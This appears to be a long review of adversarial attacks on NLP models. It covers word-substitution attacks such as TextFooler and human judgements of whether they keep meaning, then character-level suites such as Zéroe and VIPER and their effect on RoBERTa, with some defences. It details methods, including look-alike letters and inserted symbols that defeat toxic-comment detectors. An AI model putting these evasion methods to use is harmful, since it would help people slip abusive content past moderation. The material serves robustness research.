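A more basic problem is that similarity scores don't pick out synonyms very well. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested how well word similarity separates true synonyms from other kinds of replacement. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and used WordNet to find synonyms that matched each word's sense in its sentence. They measured the separation by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

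| True synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of a different sense of the word | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend" | 0.433 |

A score below 0.5 means a word's other forms tend to be closer to it than its true synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore removes true synonyms while keeping changes of tense or number, most of which are ungrammatical.

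LanguageTool should catch these errors but often misses them. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item. They found that TFAdjusted's changes are often of exactly this kind, so its perfect grammar score is partly due to errors that LanguageTool misses. TFAdjusted's change from "film" to "films" in the Philip Glass review is a mild example.

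The sentence similarity check has a comparable weakness. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news item and measured similarity to the original with the encoder that TextFooler uses. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, the score stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher, while attacks often set the minimum score at about 0.85 or lower.

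BERT's true rate of failure on valid synonym swaps could be higher or lower than TFAdjusted's 10.6% success rate on MR, because some of the attack's successes may be ungrammatical and it never tested some valid swaps on the model. The result still shows that most of TextFooler's successes depended on replacements well outside the range that people reliably accept.

### Rating one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers judge individual word swaps from attacks on BERT, using the AG News and Yelp datasets. For each of four attacks, workers rated 100 swaps as bare word pairs and another 100 inside a short stretch of text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning is preserved) to 7 (strongly agree). In a trial run, many workers said that swapping "good" for "bad" preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note that the question was about meaning, not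 whether both words fit.

| Attack | Average, word pair alone | Average, in context | Swaps rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree". BAE scored worst despite having the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four.

PWWS lost the most when workers saw the context. It takes synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of a word the sentence uses. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" keeps the meaning, but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend". Chiang and Lee automatically sorted 26,600 PWWS swaps on AG News and found that 20.2% matched the right sense and 75.4% came from a different one.

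An attack usually makes several swaps, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all of them would be valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

P(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid with one swap, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. The average chance across all attacks is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-ATTACK and about 1% for BAE. The paper's claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these averages.

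The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept the whole text. But good swaps may cluster, since some texts are full of words with easy synonyms. At the extreme, if every swap were good in 24% of the texts and bad in the rest, 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed. The 4% figure is therefore too uncertain to take literally, although even 24% would be a small minority.

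The replacement words are often rare in BERT's training data, so Hauser and colleagues also retrained BERT on extra copies of the training texts. In these copies, they replaced up to 40% of the words, focusing on the most important ones, with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. They then added a step that makes eight versions of each incoming text, swaps 40% of the eligible words at random in each, and adds up the model's outputs. This lowered the success rate to 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp, and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one point.

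The second step is less impressive than it looks, because TextFooler searched for its examples without that step in place. A model that handles saved examples well may still be vulnerable to a new attack. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to attack the whole system as one model.

Training models on the examples an attack generates has given mixed results. Jin and colleagues reported that this training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues repeated the MR test with five random seeds and found no significant gain, whether they used TextFooler's 7,382 examples or TFAdjusted's 825. Hauser and colleagues found that adding TextFooler's examples lowered the attack's success rate to 56.2% on AG News but did not help on Yelp.

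### A different meaning but the same label

An altered text can change in meaning but keep its label, as when a film review loses much of its detail but is still clearly negative. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured changes in both meaning and label, with 378 participants, nine word-replacement attacks and more than 3,000 texts. The attacks targeted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three sets of film and service reviews, and no text was longer than 50 words.

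Each participant first saw five original and five altered texts, one at a time. They labeled the sentiment of each and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared four other altered texts with their originals and rated how well each kept the original's meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The table covers seven of the nine attacks.

| Text | Correct sentiment | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
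|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

People gave the wrong label to 28% of the altered texts, the figure Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise, and to 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the 28%. The differences between attacks are more informative. People's error rate on TextFooler's texts was within three points of their rate on the originals, and the gap is not statistically significant. On texts altered by BAE and CLARE, people did little better than the 50% they would get by guessing, so many of the texts counted as successes for those attacks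 had changed sentiment or become unclear.

These figures help reconcile the earlier studies. TextFooler's meaning score of 2.47, between "somehow" and "almost", fits Morris and colleagues' finding that people were unsure whether the meaning had survived. But readers could still tell good reviews from bad ones nearly as well as before, which fits Jin and colleagues' 92% agreement on labels. Most of TextFooler's successes on sentiment are genuine model errors if only the correct label has to stay the same, but many don't qualify if the sentence must also keep its meaning.

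Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words for most attacks, so their sample was not typical of what the attacks produce and may over-represent heavily altered texts. People found texts with more changes more suspicious and less clear, but the amount of change had no measurable effect on whether they gave the right label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that the attacks are impractical wherever people read the text, because participants suspected most of the altered examples. Suspicion matters only if the attacker needs to avoid it, and other researchers argue that real attackers often don't. The study gives another reason to distrust automatic grammar checks, since LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants reported them in 38.9%.

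### Why entailment labels change more easily

Changes in meaning matter much more in natural language inference, where even a small one can change the correct label. Jin and colleagues list such changes, like changing "kid" to "girl", among TextFooler's three main types of error. The other two are bad grammar and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, as when "shows the ransom money" becomes "testify the ransom money".

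As with the sentiment attacks, multiplying the success rate by the judges' label agreement gives a rough rate of valid successes. This is about 81% for TextFooler on SNLI (95.5% × 85%) and about 63% for BERT-ATTACK on MultiNLI (90.7% × 70%). Both estimates may be too low, because people also disagree about unaltered pairs. Label changes therefore inflate the success rates on entailment but are too rare to explain them, and BERT still makes many real errors. But each estimate relies on only 100 pairs, and the larger studies by Hauser and colleagues and by Dyrmishi and colleagues did not cover entailment.

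On the entailment datasets, TFAdjusted succeeds in only 7.2% of attacks on SNLI and 14.8% on MultiNLI. Morris and colleagues collected no human ratings for these datasets and used thresholds they had set on other datasets, so we don't know how many of the successful attacks changed the correct label.

### Using language models as judges

An attack can score well on automatic measures even when most of its examples lose the original meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that removes words or replaces them with a masked language model's suggestions. Its automatic results were good, but in a manual check only 7% of its examples preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. All the examples came from a fact-checking dataset, and 96% of them targeted a RoBERTa model that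 had already had adversarial training. Attacking this harder target may have required changes that did more damage to the meaning.

Some researchers now ask a large language model to judge the altered texts. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) do this in *LBA* for a word-replacement attack on models that return only a label, and report that the attack's texts preserve meaning better than those of earlier attacks. But during its search, the attack still scores candidates with the Universal Sentence Encoder and LanguageTool, the two checks that Chiang and Lee found unreliable.

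A language model can test whether meaning is preserved more exactly than a similarity score can. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instructs a model acting as judge to require that each version of a question entail the other and that both have the same correct answer. The first condition would rule out swapping "kid" for "girl", because "A girl is running" entails "A kid is running" but the reverse doesn't hold.

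The judge's standard matters as much as its ability. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors of AI-written text, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the different kinds of rewrite average scores of 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning. Three people then examined 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. But "just memorable" is fluent and on the same topic as "hardly memorable", so a rewrite can meet that standard and still change the correct label.

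Language models can also be poor judges of adversarial material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked their verdicts on whether chatbot output was harmful against human labels. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance and made attacks look more successful than they were. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike anything in the judges' training data. The study did not test judgements of meaning, but word-replacement attacks also produce odd sentences. Chiang and Lee recommend testing any automatic checker on such sentences before relying on it.

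Human checks are affordable for a fixed set of examples, and people filtered the examples in the AdvGLUE benchmark. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per judgement of meaning. At that rate, ten judgements of each of 1,000 examples would cost $600.

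## How is a suite of character-level attacks built?

A misspelled sentence keeps its meaning as long as readers can still work out the words. Character-level attacks therefore avoid most of the disputes over meaning that word replacement causes, but researchers still have to establish how much corruption people can read through. A suite combines several kinds of corruption in one test, so that a model can't score well by resisting only one of them. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) introduced such a suite, called Zéroe, with ten kinds of alteration. The suite draws on two earlier studies, one of translation systems and one of look-alike letters.

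### Typos and scrambled words in translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems on TED talks translated into English from French, German or Czech. One system, char2char, reads single characters. Nematus reads subword pieces, and charCNN reads whole words but builds its representation of each word from the letters. Belinkov and Bisk altered the source text in five ways:

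- Swap: exchange two neighbouring letters inside the word ("noise" becomes "nosie").
- Middle random: shuffle every letter except the first and last ("nisoe").
- Fully random: shuffle all the letters ("iones").
- Keyboard typo: replace one letter with a neighbouring key ("noide").
- Natural error: replace the word with a mistake that someone really made when writing it.

The natural errors came from Wikipedia edits for French, Wikipedia edits and learners' writing for German, and essays by non-native speakers for Czech. Belinkov and Bisk replaced a word with an error whenever they had one for it, which covered 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. They applied the artificial changes to every word, except that they left words of fewer than four letters out of the swaps and middle shuffles.

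The table gives the results for Czech in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

| System | Clean text | Swap | Middle random | Fully random | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 6.67 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 4.24 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 4.09 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

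Every system lost more than half its score under every kind of error. Nematus scored highest of the three on clean text, but one mistyped letter per word reduced its score to almost zero. Natural errors did the least damage, but they affected only half the words, so the table can't show whether they are easier to handle.

A spell-checker helped only a little. Natural errors cut Google Translate's score on French from 43.3 to 16.7, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell-checker raised it to 21.4. On Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, spell-checking lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2.

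Training on corrupted text worked much better, but mainly against the kind of corruption used in training. A charCNN model trained on fully scrambled French scored 39.73 on such text, up from 1.71, but only 3.11 on keyboard typos. Training on a mixture of scrambling, typos and natural errors gave scores between 31.77 and 36.97 on clean text and all five kinds of error. No model trained only on artificial errors did well on natural ones. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors and found that 34% came from the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters, neither of which their artificial changes produce.

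They offered little evidence about human readers. They cited research on reading and asked one native German speaker to translate one heavily scrambled sentence. The speaker translated it correctly, but char2char and Nematus did not.

### VIPER's look-alike letters

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, studied a single kind of attack but tested people on it more carefully. Their program, VIPER, goes through a text character by character and replaces each one with probability p. It chooses the replacement from one of three sets of look-alikes:

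- The image-based set compares pictures of the characters. Each picture is a grid of 24 by 24 pixels, and its 576 brightness values serve as the character's coordinates. The 20 nearest characters are its neighbours.
- The description-based set uses the official Unicode names. The letter à can replace a, for example, because its name also includes "small letter a".
- The easy set has one hand-picked accented version of each letter, such as ĉ for c.

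Six university employees and students with native or near-native English typed what they thought the original sentences were. Each condition had 60 to 120 sentences. Even with p at 0.8, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average with every set. They perfectly restored 75% of the sentences altered with the easy set, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered sentences, where they could only make copying mistakes. The image-based set was the hardest to read. It can turn one letter into another, such as h into b, and it also changes digits, which a reader usually can't guess from the rest of the sentence.

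The models did far worse. A model that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its performance when p was 0.1. Three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on all scored below 60% of their results on unaltered text when p was 0.4. A classifier of toxic comments held up best. It did not lose 30% until p reached 0.9, but even at 0.1 it gave about a quarter of the toxic comments a lower toxicity score. The largest drop on any task was 82%.

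The easy and description-based sets hurt the models almost equally, although people found the easy set much easier. An accent that a reader barely notices still gives the character a different code, and the models had no information about what characters look like. Eger and colleagues tried to supply that information by representing characters as images. This did not help word labelling on its own, but combined with training on altered text it recovered about 20 percentage points of the clean score at p = 0.5, compared with 12 for the training alone. Against the easy set, converting each odd character to the nearest ordinary one removed nearly all the damage.

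### Zéroe's ten alterations

Eger and Benz wanted as many kinds of attack as possible, provided people could still read the altered text. The table shows how each attack changes the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless" and the human ability they cite to justify the attack.

| Attack | Altered sentence | Rule | Claimed human ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Aadrreavsil aacttks are hmarsels | Shuffle all letters except the first and last | Understanding words whose first and last letters are in place |
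| Full shuffle | idaAasvrler tstkaac are harmless | Shuffle all letters | None |
| Intruders | (first word broken up by spaces) at:ta:ck:s are h}ar}m}less | Insert a space or symbol between letters, using the same one throughout a word | Ignoring unobtrusive symbols |
| Disemvowel | dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss | Remove a, e, i, o and u | Reading text-message shorthand |
| Truncate | Adversaria attack are harmles | Remove the last letter | Predicting a word's ending from its beginning |
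| Segmentation | Adversarial attacksare harmless | Join neighbouring words | Finding word boundaries, which infants learn to do |
| Keyboard typo | Adverssrial attaxks are harmless | Replace letters with neighbouring keys | None stated; imitates typing errors |
| Natural typo | Adversarial attacs rae harmless | Use a recorded error from Wikipedia's edit history | None stated; uses real errors |
| Phonetic | Advorcariel attaks are harmless | Change the spelling but keep the sound | Understanding creative spelling |
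| Visual | Ädusrsarīał aṯtacķṣ āre häruplēs | Replace letters with look-alikes | Recognising similar-looking symbols |

Eger and Benz give the number of attacks as nine in the abstract and don't explain the difference. They may not have counted full shuffling, which they included for completeness without expecting people to cope with it. The disemvowelling attack should also skip words of three letters or fewer to keep text readable, but the example shortens "are" to "r".

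Inner shuffling, full shuffling and the two kinds of typo closely follow Belinkov and Bisk's study, and the visual attack builds on VIPER. The suite does not include synonyms or paraphrases. Eger and Benz argue that people trying to get past a social media filter are more likely to misspell words than to use synonyms or paraphrases, but this claim needs its own evidence.

### Finding look-alikes and sound-alikes

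Most of the rules take a few lines of code, but the visual and phonetic attacks need trained networks.

For the visual attack, Eger and Benz drew each of about 65,000 Unicode characters as a 24-by-24 greyscale image and trained a network on the images. One part of the network, the encoder, compresses an image into 256 numbers. A second part redraws the image from those numbers, and a third is trained to distinguish redrawn images from real ones, which pushes the second to produce more convincing shapes. Only the encoder is needed after training. Characters whose 256 numbers are similar should look alike, so the attack replaces a letter with one of its 20 nearest neighbours by those numbers. Eger and Benz chose this method over VIPER's direct comparison of pixels because people recognise letters by their shape and the arrangement of their parts.

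A more elaborate network doesn't necessarily find more readable substitutes. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) generated 400 pairs of altered words with several methods and ranked them by eye. They preferred the words made by simply comparing pixels 73% of the time, compared with 66% for CLIP, 41% for BEIT and 23% for DETR, which are all image networks. They didn't test the network in Zéroe, so its substitutes could be better or worse than VIPER's.

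The phonetic attack converts a word to sounds and back:

1. A network trained on a pronunciation dictionary turns the spelling into a sequence of sounds.
2. A second network turns the sounds into a spelling, which may differ from the original because English can spell the same sound in several ways.
3. A third network checks that the new word still sounds like the old one. If not, the attack discards it.

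Eger and Benz added the check because some of the new spellings had very different pronunciations. They trained it on pairs of words in four groups, from identical to different in sound, with about 5,000 examples of each. Many pairs came from the pronunciation dictionary, and others were homophones or internet slang such as "luv" for "love". To sort the dictionary pairs, they calculated

sim(π₁, π₂) = 1 − d(π₁, π₂) / min(|π₁|, |π₂|)

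where π₁ and π₂ are the two sequences of sounds, |π| is the length of a sequence, and d is the number of sounds that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. "Byte" and "bite" sound the same, so d is 0 and the formula gives 1. But the published cut-offs put pairs with a score of 0 in the "identical" group and those above 0.3 in the "different" group. These cut-offs make sense only for the fraction on the right, which measures distance, so the formula or the cut-offs must contain a mistake.

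The attack is also weak in practice, because the second network often returns the original spelling and the check removes some of the changed ones. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), one of whom also co-wrote Zéroe, judged the phonetic attack too mild and replaced it in *BERT-Defense*. Their version looks up a word's sounds in a dictionary, then picks letters for each sound at random, weighted by how often English spells the sound that way. A higher p makes unusual spellings more likely. The new attack turns "A man is driving a car" into "Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar".

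### Choosing which words to attack

Zéroe sets the strength of an attack with a number p, the target share of words to alter. Eger and Benz use three levels: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For each text, the procedure is:

1. Draw a word at random from those not yet drawn.
2. Attack it with probability p.
3. Stop once the share of attacked words reaches p, or when there are no words left to draw. Otherwise, return to step 1.

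As written, this attacks fewer words than p suggests. Suppose a sentence has ten words and p is 0.5. If the procedure tossed a coin for all ten, it would attack five words on average, with more than five in 38% of sentences and fewer than five in another 38%. The stopping rule cuts the high counts down to five, but nothing raises the low ones. If B is the number of attacks that ten coin tosses would give, the average becomes

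E[min(B, 5)] = 5 − Σₖ₌₆¹⁰ (k − 5) · C(10, k) / 2¹⁰ = 5 − 630/1024 ≈ 4.4

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from ten. At p = 0.2 the average is 1.5 words instead of 2, and about 11% of ten-word sentences escape unaltered. The shortfall matters less in long texts. In a 100-word comment at p = 0.5, the procedure attacks about 48 words. Using either the coin toss or the quota alone would have avoided the problem.

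Zéroe picks the words to alter at random, without consulting the model, whereas TextFooler searches for the words that a particular model depends on. Zéroe's scores therefore measure how well a model handles typical corruption, not the worst an attacker could find. Because its altered texts don't depend on any model, researchers can reuse them to compare new ones. Saved TextFooler examples are less suitable for this because they make models other than the one attacked look too robust.

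### Why equal p does not mean equal damage

Some attacks make one change to each chosen word, and others make several. Intruders, keyboard typos and the visual attack use a second probability, φ, to decide how many characters to change within a word. Eger and Benz set φ equal to p, so raising p makes these attacks change more words and more characters within each word.

Take a sentence of ten six-letter words. Truncation removes one letter from each attacked word. The visual attack replaces each of the six letters with probability φ, and the intruder attack inserts a symbol in each of the five gaps with the same probability. On average, the changes are:

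| p | Words attacked | Letters removed by truncation | Symbols inserted by intruders | Letters replaced by the visual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 30 | 36 |

At the lowest level, the three attacks change nearly the same number of characters, but at the highest level the visual attack changes almost five times as many as truncation. Eger and Benz acknowledge that the attacks aren't directly comparable. RoBERTa did worst under the visual and intruder attacks, possibly in part because they change so much of the text.

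Word length also limits some attacks. In "The boy could not solve the problem so he asked for help", only five of the twelve words have more than three letters, so disemvowelling can't change the other seven at any value of p. Inner shuffling can't change them either, since a word of three letters or fewer has at most one inner letter. Segmentation joins the first two words with probability p, then lowers the probability to p², p³ and so on for each word after that, to avoid very long strings.

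### Can people read the altered text?

The changes in Zéroe count as adversarial attacks only if people can still read the altered text, but Eger and Benz report no reading test of their own. They rely on earlier research, some of which supports a weaker claim than the suite requires.

For inner shuffling, they cite *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* by Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), who tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences. About 40% of the words had letters out of order.

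| Position of the moved letters | Example | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | could not solve | 255 |
| Inside the word | cuold not slove | 227 |
| End of the word | coudl not sloev | 189 |
| Beginning of the word | oculd not oslve | 163 |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half said they hadn't understood a few of the words. The changes were also milder than Zéroe's. "Cuold" has two neighbouring letters exchanged, while Zéroe's inner shuffle can turn "Adversarial" into "Aadrreavsil" and, at p = 0.8, attacks most of the words. Rayner and colleagues warn that their figures probably understate how much scrambling hinders reading, because they did not scramble short words or function words.

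Replaced letters are much harder to read than moved ones. In a 1975 experiment, replacing letters inside a word with similar-looking ones, as in "pncblem" for "problem", doubled reading time. Dissimilar letters tripled it inside a word and quadrupled it at the start. Comprehension also suffered, except with similar-looking letters inside the word. Zéroe's keyboard-typo attack chooses letters by their place on the keyboard, not their appearance, and can change any part of a word, so at high p its typos may be harder to read than their familiar look suggests.

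The evidence for segmentation is indirect, because infants learn to find word boundaries in speech, not in print. *Reading without spaces* (Mirault, Snell and Grainger, 2019) reports that earlier studies found unspaced text 40% to 70% slower to read. In the paper's own experiment, French readers correctly judged whether a word had appeared in a sentence 98% of the time when the sentence had spaces and 90% when it didn't. Zéroe removes only some of the spaces, so its effect on readers should be smaller.

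The visual attack has better support. *Breaking the boundaries*, a study of how people recognise words, describes an experiment in which briefly showing people "M4T3R14L" sped up their responses to "MATERIAL". People also coped with text in which each character had an 80% chance of being replaced by VIPER, whereas Zéroe's highest level replaces about 60% of the letters in the ten-word example above. But those readers saw substitutes from VIPER's sets, not from Zéroe's network.

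Keller and colleagues later ran at least part of the missing test. They gave 27 crowd workers three worked examples each and asked each worker to restore about 60 sentences. The test had nine attack conditions and an unaltered one, each with 40 sentences, and four workers saw each sentence. The workers struggled with full shuffling, as Eger and Benz had expected. In one sentence that had been attacked twice, a worker restored "regulafors essacf" as "regulators escape" instead of "regulators access". Overall, the workers did no better than a program that combined spelling distance with BERT's predictions from context and had rules tailored to several of the attacks.

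This test doesn't show whether people can read text altered by the original Zéroe suite. Most conditions used p = 0.3, well below the suite's middle level, and Keller and colleagues replaced the phonetic and visual attacks with their own versions. Restoring a sentence exactly is also harder than labeling it, since a reader could miss a word in a toxic comment and still see that it was an insult.

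A better suite would set its limits by whether people can still read the text instead of by how much of it has changed. Seth and colleagues found that the amount of change does not reliably predict legibility. They collected about 30,000 judgements in which crowd workers saw two altered versions of a word and chose the more legible one, or said that both or neither could be read. A simple model based only on the number of changed letters and how distant the substitutes were agreed with the researchers' own judgements of legibility just 56.7% of the time. A network that took images of the words as input predicted the workers' judgements much better, with an F1 score of 0.91 for telling legible words from illegible ones. An attack could use such a network to reject unreadable words before they reach the model being tested, although the workers judged words without the context of a sentence.

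## How did RoBERTa do under character-level attacks, and does training on them help?

Eger and Benz tested RoBERTa with Zéroe on entailment, part-of-speech tagging and toxic-comment detection. In tagging, the model labels every word in a sentence as one of 17 types, such as noun or verb. In toxic-comment detection, it scores each comment for several labels, including "threat" and "insult". Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa on ordinary text for each task and altered only the test texts.

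The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI entailment pairs, where it scored 90.41% without attacks. The perturbation level p is the target share of words to alter.

| Attack | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | 87.40% | 84.75% | 82.80% |
| Truncate | 79.83% | 72.87% | 72.02% |
| Segmentation | 86.08% | 77.53% | 69.14% |
| Natural typo | 78.43% | 65.60% | 56.31% |
| Inner shuffle | 67.70% | 53.35% | 51.55% |
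| Keyboard typo | 76.93% | 60.21% | 44.16% |
| Disemvowel | 72.24% | 51.62% | 41.00% |
| Full shuffle | 70.35% | 45.70% | 38.35% |
| Intruders | 75.97% | 52.25% | 34.70% |
| Visual | 53.07% | 35.26% | 34.37% |

The visual attack, which replaces letters with look-alikes, lowers RoBERTa's score almost to chance (about 33% with three labels) by p = 0.5. The phonetic attack does little harm, but it often leaves words unchanged, so RoBERTa's score of 82.80% is weak evidence of how well it copes with creative spelling. At p = 0.2, shuffling only each word's inner letters hurt RoBERTa slightly more than shuffling all of them, although people find the inner shuffle much easier to read.

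Inserted symbols did the most damage to tagging, cutting accuracy from 96.65% to 18.15% at p = 0.8, while look-alike letters cut it to 22.44%. For toxic comment detection, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.93 to 0.66 with inserted symbols and to 0.48 with look-alike letters. This area is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The other eight attacks left it at 0.74 or higher. Eger and Benz suggest that typing errors and run-together words did less harm here because online comments already contain many of them, so RoBERTa's training data included them.

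### Comparing scores between tasks

Accuracy and the area under the curve are different measures, so Eger and Benz divide each score by the score on unaltered text:

s*(p) = s(p) / s(0)

A relative score of 1 means the attack did no harm. A model that has learned nothing still scores above 0, because it gets some answers right by guessing. Guessing gives about 33% on entailment (a relative score of about 0.37), 16% on tagging (0.17) and 0.5 on toxic comments (0.54).

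The same relative score can describe very different results. Natural typos at p = 0.8 lower the tagger's accuracy from 96.65% to 50.06%, a relative score of 0.52, but it still gets half the words right, three times the rate for guessing. Look-alike letters lower the toxic-comment detector's score from 0.93 to 0.48, which is also a relative score of 0.52, and the detector can no longer tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

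A fairer comparison subtracts the chance level c from both scores:

(s(p) − c) / (s(0) − c)

By this measure, inserting symbols at p = 0.8 leaves RoBERTa with about 2% of its advantage over guessing on entailment, 3% on tagging and 37% on toxic comments.

### Why look-alikes and inserted symbols do most damage

Part of the explanation is the amount of text changed. Eger and Benz found a roughly linear relationship between relative score and edit distance, the number of character edits between the original and altered texts. They conclude that an attacker mainly needs to change many characters, as the visual and intruder attacks do at p = 0.8.

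The kind of change also matters. At p = 0.2, RoBERTa lost 37 points on entailment under the visual attack, which swaps letters for look-alikes, and 13 under the keyboard-typo attack, even though the two attacks should replace similar numbers of letters at any given p.

Eger and Benz attribute the difference partly to RoBERTa's tokeniser, which splits words containing unfamiliar characters into pieces that RoBERTa rarely or never saw in training. The tokeniser can represent any character by falling back on the bytes that encode it, but an accented letter may then become two or three rare pieces in the middle of a word.

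The extra pieces also make the input longer, and Eger and Benz suggest that some texts may have exceeded RoBERTa's maximum length and lost their endings. This could well have affected long comments, but it probably doesn't explain the entailment results, because RoBERTa normally accepts 512 pieces and an SNLI pair has only a couple of dozen words. Eger and Benz also think the tokeniser helps against the segmentation attack, partly undoing it by splitting joined words back into familiar pieces.

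### Training on altered text

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, separates adversarial training methods that build worst-case changes into a model's loss from those that train it on attacked examples. Eger and Benz trained on attacked examples, mixing all three perturbation levels, and compared three choices of training attack. They measured the gain in relative score, where 10 points means a rise of 0.10.

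| Attack used in training | Tagging | Entailment | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same attack as in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| All the attacks except the one in the test | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One different attack | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Training on the same attack works best, but Eger and Benz call this an unrealistic upper bound, since a defender would have to know which attack was coming. Training on all the other attacks is closer to a defender's situation when a new attack appears. The next table shows how the averages translate into entailment accuracy at p = 0.8.

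| Attack in the test | No defence | Trained on the same attack | Trained on all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 34.37% | Not reported | 40.22% |
| Intruders | 34.70% | 80.76% | 61.07% |
| Full shuffle | 38.35% | 76.96% | 51.73% |
| Disemvowel | 41.00% | 84.16% | 66.60% |
| Keyboard typo | 44.16% | 79.82% | 61.83% |
| Inner shuffle | 51.55% | Not reported | 68.54% |
| Natural typo | 56.31% | 84.06% | 67.40% |
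| Segmentation | 69.14% | 86.42% | 62.83% |
| Truncate | 72.02% | 87.44% | 81.62% |
| Phonetic | 82.80% | 89.19% | 85.34% |

Training on the other attacks recovers considerable accuracy against inserted symbols and missing vowels, but little against look-alikes, and it lowers accuracy against segmentation. On tagging, it hardly helps against the strongest attack, inserted symbols at p = 0.8, where accuracy rises from 18.15% to 19.44%. The average gain of 20 points from training on the same attack may be too high, because the published entailment results omit training on look-alikes, the hardest attack.

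The retrained toxic-comment detectors all did better on unaltered comments too, where the area under the curve rose from 0.93 to between 0.96 and 0.98. That alone accounts for three to five points of relative score, so about half of the 7-point gain from training on a different attack seems to be general improvement. On tagging and entailment, scores on unaltered text usually fell by a point or two.

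After training on fully shuffled text, RoBERTa scored 76.96% on entailment pairs that people would struggle to read. It seems to have learned to undo one kind of corruption, which differs from how people read damaged text.

### Which attacks protect against which

Eger and Benz trained a separate tagger on each attack, tested it on all of them, and sorted the attacks into three groups. The first group consists of truncation, disemvowelling, intruders, look-alikes and both kinds of typo, which remove, insert or replace characters. Training on one of these attacks tends to help against the others. The second group consists of the two shuffles, which change the order of letters. The phonetic attack is the only one in the third group, and training on it lowers the tagger's accuracy under almost every other attack. Training on an attack from one of the other groups can also lower accuracy under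 attacks outside that group. A tagger trained on full shuffling scored 39.12% with inserted symbols at p = 0.5, down from 46.91% without adversarial training.

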